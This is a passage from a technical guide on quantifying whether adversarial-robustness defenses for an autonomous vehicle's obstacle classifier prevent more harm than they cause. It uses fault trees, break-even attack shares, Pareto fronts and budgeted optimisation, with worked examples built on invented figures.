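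But a set with one failure gets the same rating as a set with several equally likely ones. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss 5% of obstacles, and experts rate both failures as medium. If their errors are independent, a vehicle that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses only 0.25% of obstacles, but the rating stays at medium and doesn't reflect the benefit of redundancy.

Side effects can disappear in the same way. If adversarial training raises F1 from 1.2% to 3.2% and both values count as medium, the defense appears to have no side effect. Analysts also can't tell from the ratings whether an attack of medium effort is a greater risk than a failure of medium probability. They should therefore use measured numbers for the fault leaves wherever possible, and keep ratings for attacker effort.

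Car manufacturers already have a scheme for rating attack feasibility, defined in the vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) describes a planned addition, targeted attack feasibility, which is the rating engineers want to reach after adding security measures. This rating is a goal, so it shouldn't go into the tree as a measured value.

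Effort ratings also go out of date. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks couldn't be automated. By March 2025, the best AI agent in Carlini, Rando and colleagues' benchmark had a 21% success rate against real-world defenses, and agents have improved greatly since then. An attack that once took an expert weeks may no longer deserve a "high effort" rating.

### What the standards say

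The NIST taxonomy warns that results from different papers often can't be compared because the papers use different assumptions and methods. It recommends that researchers try to break their own defenses and measure robustness and accuracy together. It sets no minimum values and deliberately leaves open how organizations should decide which systems to use.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI in safety-related vehicle systems. It helps manufacturers build a safety argument for each project. ISO, the international standards organization, explains that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements. The document includes guidance on metrics, thresholds and component tests, but leaves the analysis of hazards and risks to other standards.

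According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but no one has done this for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) cites an urgent call for research to connect vehicle risk with component error rates. A manufacturer therefore can't take a permitted value for F1 from the standard and has to do the conversion itself.

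*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends redundancy, robustness tests and data augmentation (adding altered images to the training data). The paper describes ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance for machine learning in vehicles, but finds that existing standards still leave gaps. ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026.

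More specific standards are being developed. GuardAI's *Review of EU and international standards* (2026) collected 886 standards and chose two for detailed analysis, both from the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that a third part of the series, on statistical methods, went to a vote as a draft in February 2026. A draft European standard, *prEN 18282*, contains criteria for judging whether a measure against adversarial examples and other attacks is adequate.

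### What to record with each value

A reviewer can't check a bare number. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) counts test results, logs, analyses and documentation as evidence of robustness. For a single leaf, a short record is enough. This invented example is for A2:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Retrained classifier, detector off |
| Model | Version 4.2, quantized as in the vehicle |
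| Data | 2,000 approaches to obstacles, in daylight on dry roads |
| Attack | Adaptive, with printed patterns up to 50 cm wide and full knowledge of the model |
| Testers | Outside team |
| Result | 35% of approaches, margin of error 2 points |
| Date | November 2026 |
| Measure again after | Retraining, a new camera or a stronger published attack |

Retraining the classifier invalidates the values of A2, A4, F1 and G1. It also affects M1 and M2, the leaves for attacks that the detector misses, because an adaptive attacker has to fool both the new classifier and the detector with the same pattern. The values of A1, A3, F2 and F3 remain valid because they don't depend on the classifier. If engineers change only the detector's threshold, they need new values for its missed attacks, its false alarms and how often people ignore the detector.

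A value can also become invalid when nothing in the vehicle has changed. If researchers publish a stronger attack, A2 may then be too low, while F1 is unaffected. ISO covers both situations, with one section on retraining and renewed validation and another on regularly re-evaluating the safety argument.

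## Computing the net effect and choosing defenses

Once every leaf has a value, an analyst can calculate whether a defense prevents more harm than it causes. The answer depends heavily on the attack share, because the defense has side effects all the time but helps only during an attack.

### The procedure

1. Fix a configuration, including each defense's settings.
2. Give every leaf the value that belongs to this configuration, including fault leaves such as F1.
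3. Calculate each top event with all attack steps off, and again with the attack under way.
4. Combine the two results using the attack share.
5. Repeat this for the other configurations and compare them, one top event at a time.

If e is the probability of the top event without an attack, a its probability under attack and s the attack share, step 4 is:

overall probability = (1 − s) × e + s × a

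For example, the tree for a failure to brake could have a printed pattern as its only attack. Without an attack, only faults can cause the failure. If the classifier misses 0.08% of obstacles (F1) and the camera (F2) and the controller or brakes (F3) each fail in 0.01% of cases, e is 0.1%. During the attack, A1 is certain. If the pattern fools the classifier 80% of the time (A2), a is 80.02%, because the faults can still occur when the pattern fails. If the attacker could also take over the camera link, the analyst would use the larger of the two attack values.

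### The braking example with numbers

The values in this example are invented. "Missed" means that the vehicle fails to brake for an obstacle:

| Configuration | Missed without an attack | Missed under attack | Added needless stops per 100 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.1% | 80% | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 0.3% | 30% | 0 |
| Detector | 0.1% | 8% | 0.05 |

Needless stops happen on clear roads, so comparing them with missed obstacles requires a common unit. In this example, the detector causes 5 needless stops in the time the vehicle takes to meet 10,000 obstacles. Retraining would usually change this number too, but the example leaves that out.

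Suppose an attacker has put a pattern on 1 in 10,000 obstacles. Of 10 million obstacles, 1,000 then carry a pattern:

| Configuration | Ordinary obstacles missed | Attacked obstacles missed | Total | Share of all obstacles | Added needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 9,999 | 800 | 10,799 | 0.108% | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 29,997 | 300 | 30,297 | 0.303% | 0 |
| Detector | 9,999 | 80 | 10,079 | 0.101% | 5,000 |

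Adversarial training prevents 500 misses and causes about 20,000. The detector prevents 720 misses and causes 5,000 needless stops, or about seven for each miss it prevents. The detector is worth having only if a needless stop does less than about a seventh as much harm as a missed obstacle. That seems plausible for a brief loss of speed on an empty road, but less so for a full stop in dense traffic.

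If only 1 in 10 million obstacles carried a pattern, the detector would cause about 7,000 needless stops for each miss it prevented.

### The break-even attack share

Suppose a defense adds Δe to the misses without an attack and takes Δa off the misses under attack. It reduces the total number of misses if s × Δa is larger than (1 − s) × Δe. The two sides are equal at the break-even attack share:

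s* = Δe / (Δe + Δa)

For adversarial training in the example, the break-even attack share is 0.2 / (0.2 + 50) = 0.4%, or about 1 in 250 obstacles. An analyst who knows only that the attack share lies between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 can already reject the retrained model, because even the upper end is only 1/40 of the break-even share.

The detector adds no misses, so it reduces them at any attack share. However, it increases the other top event, needless stops, and weighing these against misses requires a judgment about how harmful each is. If a needless stop counts as a fraction w of a missed obstacle, the detector breaks even at an attack share of roughly w × 0.05 / 72. This is about 1 in 1,400 with w = 1 and about 1 in 144,000 with w = 0.01. At an attack share of 1 in 10,000, the detector is therefore a good choice if w = 0.01 but a bad one if w = 1.

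A defense's break-even share also depends on which other defenses are on. With the detector running, only 8% of attacks succeed, so adversarial training can lower the success rate by at most 8 points. If it still adds 0.2 points of ordinary misses, its break-even share rises to at least 0.2 / 8.2 = 2.4%, six times as high as before.

The attack share in the formula should count only attacks that the defense affects. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Neither method requires knowledge of machine learning, and adversarial training doesn't prevent either. If half of all attackers worked this way, the total attack share would have to reach about 0.8% before adversarial training had a net benefit.

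### Break-even shares of published models

The gesture classifiers that Lechner and colleagues trained for a robot show how high the break-even share can be. The differences here are in percentage points:

| Robust model | Compared with | Added errors on ordinary images | Reduction in successful attacks | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, attack budget 2 | Ordinary ResNet50 | 17.5 | 53.0 | 25% |
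| Large transformer, attack budget 8 | Best ordinary model, a small transformer | 5.2 | 88.9 | 5.5% |
| Large transformer, attack budget 8 | Its own ordinary version | −3.0 | 68.9 | None |

The robust ResNet50 makes fewer errors overall only if someone attacks at least a quarter of the images. For the robust large transformer, one image in 18 is enough. It made fewer errors of both kinds than its own ordinary version, so the formula gives no break-even share for that comparison. But an engineer who would otherwise install the small transformer has to use the middle row.

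These results are rough because the team measured clean and robust accuracy on different images. The large transformer's robust accuracy (89.7%) is slightly higher than its clean accuracy (88.9%), which would be impossible on a single set of images if the attacker could also leave an image unchanged. Results also varied between training runs. Changing the difference in clean accuracy by one standard deviation in either direction gives a break-even share between about 1.6% and 9%.

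The choice of comparison matters for the models in Bunzel's benchmark too. The following shares use the average losses in clean accuracy and the average robust accuracies, and assume that every attack on an undefended model succeeds:

| Image collection | Compared with the best undefended model | Compared with a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18% | 12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 35% |
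| ImageNet | 28% | 15% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model does better than average, with a break-even share of 7.3% against the best undefended model. All these figures include every kind of error. Counting only missed obstacles could raise or lower the share.

A stronger attack can quickly make a break-even share obsolete, as happened to one early estimate. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained a model to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked version, and reported 27.9% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, their results justified using this model instead of an undefended one if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, then used a stronger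 attack that reduced the model's accuracy to 0.6%. With a benefit of at most 0.6 points, a loss of just one point of clean accuracy would put the break-even share above 60%.

The 2018 comparison included a third model that was never the best choice at any attack share, although it was more accurate than Kannan and colleagues' model on ordinary images and more robust than the undefended one. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

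| Model | Errors on ordinary images | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100% |
| B | 4% | 80% |
| C | 5% | 20% |

Model B makes fewer errors than A only when the attack share is above 13%, but C makes fewer errors than B whenever the share is above 1.6%, so at every attack share either A or C makes fewer errors than B. An analyst who compares each defense only with the undefended system would miss this.

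### Weighting by attack share or judging by the worst case

Researchers disagree about whether to weight results by the attack share at all, and the disagreement appears even within *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Its main text argues that a defense that adds errors on ordinary inputs should count as making a system less secure, because an attacker can change nothing and wait for an input that the model gets wrong. The paper calls this the test set attack, and many published defenses make it easier.

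Co-author Ian Goodfellow disagrees in a section of his own. He thinks the number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them. He considers it too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. He would trade one kind of accuracy against the other depending on the conditions in which the system will run.

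Goodfellow's approach is the better basis for choosing a defense, and the break-even formula follows from it. But the tree should also include the test set attack. For example, if a retrained classifier misses 12% of obstacles at night, an attacker can wait until dark and leave an ordinary obstacle in the road. The tree therefore needs an attack leaf, "the attacker chooses a condition in which the classifier is weak", joined by an AND gate with the error in that condition.

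Judging defenses by the worst case removes the need to estimate how often attacks occur. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that if a model withstands the worst attack a threat model allows, no other attack within that threat model can break it. In practice, researchers approximate the worst case with strong adaptive attacks.

Another argument is that attackers respond to defenses, so the attack share isn't a constant. Suppose attackers put patterns on 1 in 100 obstacles while 80% of attacks succeed, but on only 1 in 1,000 once retraining has cut the success rate to 30%. The undefended vehicles miss 0.90% of obstacles and the retrained ones 0.33%. An analyst who counts attacks only on retrained vehicles would find a share of 0.1%, below the break-even share of 0.4%, and might remove the defense. The attacks would then return. If there is reason to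 expect this, each configuration needs its own attack share:

(1 − s₁) × e₁ + s₁ × a₁ < (1 − s₀) × e₀ + s₀ × a₀

Here, 1 stands for the defended system and 0 for the undefended one. A defense can also have the opposite effect, for example when a detector that stops the car gives pranksters a new reason to attack.

Attacks may also come in clusters. A pattern that fools one vehicle's classifier may fool every vehicle running the same model, so an attack share of 1 in 10,000 over a year could come from a single bad week. The average would then give a fair estimate of the yearly total but understate the attacks in that week.

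Even robust accuracy is partly an average, because it takes the worst change the testers can find for each image and then averages over the images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. An attacker can choose those images. Suppose a pattern works 20% of the time at nine out of ten junctions and 90% of the time at the tenth. The average is 27%, but an attacker who knows the junctions will choose the tenth and succeed 90% of the time, so the attack leaf should use 90%.

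Probabilistic robustness falls between the average and the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as a way to avoid the excessive caution of adversarial training, since a model must withstand most changes to an image instead of all of them. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, define it as the probability that a change drawn at random from a given distribution fails to fool the model. Their training method gives less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples.

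Probabilistic robustness suits fault leaves because dirt and sensor noise occur at random. It can be badly misleading for an attack leaf. If one change in 10,000 fools the classifier, probabilistic robustness is 99.99%, but an attacker who finds that change succeeds every time.

For many decisions, an upper limit on the attack share is enough. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, proves that a system's overall accuracy is at least its clean accuracy multiplied by its robust accuracy, whatever the attack share. This limit is lower than necessary, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two and can't fall below the smaller one. The paper's limit for a capped attack share is also loose. Suppose the retrained vehicle brakes for 99.7% of ordinary obstacles and 70% of attacked ones, and the attack share is at most 1 in 1,000. The paper's formula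 then gives an upper limit of 0.54% misses. The weighted average with an attack share of 1 in 1,000 gives 0.33%, which is the true maximum as long as attacks make misses more likely.

An analyst can therefore report three results for each configuration: without an attack, under attack, and at the highest plausible attack share. A manufacturer that can recall or update its vehicles quickly might base its decision on the result at the highest plausible attack share. If a single successful attack would be catastrophic, the result under attack should count for more, however rare attacks are.

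### Pareto fronts

Combining all the measures into one number requires weights that people may not agree on. A Pareto front avoids this by listing every option that no other option beats. One option beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

The usual two measures for attack-defense trees are the defender's spending and the cost of the cheapest attack that still works. Suppose three sets of defenses cost €10,000, €20,000 and €25,000, and raise the attacker's minimum cost to €3,000, €2,000 and €9,000, respectively. The second set isn't on the Pareto front, because the first costs less and forces the attacker to spend more. The defender then chooses between the first and third sets.

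This method includes side effects only if the analyst makes them a separate measure. In the braking example, all three configurations are on the front when the measures are misses without an attack, misses under attack and needless stops. If needless stops are left out, the detector beats both alternatives, and an analyst would see no reason not to choose it.

A front can still contain options that are never the best by total errors, such as Model B in the earlier table, which is on the front because neither A nor C is better in both columns. The front is useful for discarding clearly inferior options, but choosing among the rest still requires judging attack share and harm.

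### Selecting defenses within a budget

Forty possible defenses allow about a trillion configurations, too many to compare one by one. *Formal modeling and quantitative analysis of security using attack-defense trees* (Wideł, 2019) and *Exploiting attack–defense trees to find an optimal set of countermeasures* (Fila and Widel, 2020) instead use integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best combination of yes-or-no decisions.

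The method starts by listing each attack together with the smallest sets of defenses that stop it. In Wideł's example, a thief wants to take money from a bank account:

| Attack | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Watch the victim enter the PIN, then steal the card | Covering the keypad |
| Trick the victim into revealing the online login | A code sent by text message |
| Guess the login | A strong password or the code |
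| Guess the login and steal the phone | A strong password |

Three other attacks, such as forcing the victim to reveal the PIN, aren't on the list because none of these defenses can stop them.

The program has a variable for each defense, which is 1 if the defender uses it and 0 otherwise. Other variables record which attacks still succeed. The total cost must stay within the budget. The defender can maximize either the number of blocked attacks or the cost of the cheapest listed attack that still succeeds. If the three defenses cost the same and the budget covers one, a strong password or the code is best, because each stops two attacks. If the budget covers two, every pair stops three attacks, so the defender can't choose between the pairs by counting blocked attacks.

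In an attack-defense tree, adding a defense never helps the attacker, as Wideł also proves, so a defense's only drawback is its cost. The program would therefore recommend a code sent to a customer's phone whenever it was affordable and useful, even though a customer who has lost her phone can't receive the code or access her own money.

An analyst can add side effects through a second budget. If hₖ is the harm that defense k causes and xₖ is its variable, the extra condition is:

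h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + … ≤ H

H might be the highest acceptable number of needless stops. This assumes the harms are independent, which is doubtful for combinations such as adversarial training and preprocessing. Each pair of defenses that interacts needs another variable, which equals 1 when both are on and is multiplied by the extra harm they cause together.

Partial protection is also awkward to model, because in the basic version a defense either stops an attack or doesn't. Wideł sketches a version in which defenses can fail at random. In that version, cutting attack success from 80% to 30% would correspond to a defense that works 62.5% of the time.

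The five machine-learning defenses have 32 on-off configurations, and comparing these directly is easier than optimization and lets each configuration have its own measured values. Optimization becomes useful when the tree includes dozens of ordinary security measures, although Wideł notes that listing the attacks and defenses is the bottleneck and can take exponentially long as the tree grows.

The best set of defenses can change after deployment. The review *Tackling Cyberattacks through AI-based Reactive Systems* (2023) suggests extending the method to account for changes caused by attacks or new defenses. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) describes software that regenerates a tree of attacks and faults when a system such as a drone changes its own configuration, then recalculates the risk. Similarly, a vehicle could switch its detector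 on only where the attack share is likely to exceed the break-even share.

However, their software takes attack probabilities from a public score that predicts whether someone will exploit a known software vulnerability. A classifier's weakness to printed patterns will rarely have such a score, so an engineer would have to supply the probability.

### Asking questions of the tree

Soltani and colleagues' query language for attack-fault-defense trees has three types of query. The first checks whether an event occurs in a given scenario, the second checks whether it occurs in all scenarios or in at least one, and the third returns the smallest scenarios that cause it. In the Gridshield case study, one query checks whether turning Gridshield on is always enough to prevent an overload.

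The smallest scenarios can include defenses as well as attacks and failures, so a side effect can appear as a result such as {D, F4}, where the detector is on and its false alarms last too long. An analyst can also search for side effects directly. With T for the top event and D for the defense, the query is:

∃R (T[D ↦ 1] ∧ ¬T[D ↦ 0])

This check looks for a scenario R in which the top event occurs with the defense on but not with it off. In the braking tree, F4 alone is such a scenario for the detector. An attack-defense tree never has such a scenario for any defense.

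The language doesn't calculate probabilities, which Soltani and colleagues leave as an extension, so it can't show whether a side effect outweighs the benefit. The methods differ in how they can represent side effects:

| Method | Result | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of configurations | Probability of each top event | Yes, as probabilities |
| Pareto front | All options that no other option beats | Yes, if they are one of the measures |
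| Integer linear programming | Best selection within a budget | Only as a cost or an added limit |
| Query language | Yes, no or a list of scenarios | Yes, but without probabilities |

A sensible order is to use queries to find the side effects, measure them, and then compare the configurations.

### Checks for a reviewer

- Switch off all attack steps and turn on each defense in turn. If no result ever changes, the side effects are probably missing.
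- Make sure that each total uses values from a single configuration, including the detector's threshold.
- Check that the comparison is with the model the vehicle would otherwise use.
- Look for more than one kind of attack test. When *Auto-ART* tested ten models with attacks that limit the size of the change in different ways, robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the most damaging kind than under the standard one.
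- Convert missed obstacles and needless stops to the same unit, such as events per 10,000 obstacles.
- Recalculate the break-even attack share and compare it with the whole plausible range. If it falls inside that range, the tree doesn't settle the choice.
- Ask whether the attack share was measured with the defense on, and what attackers would do if it were off.
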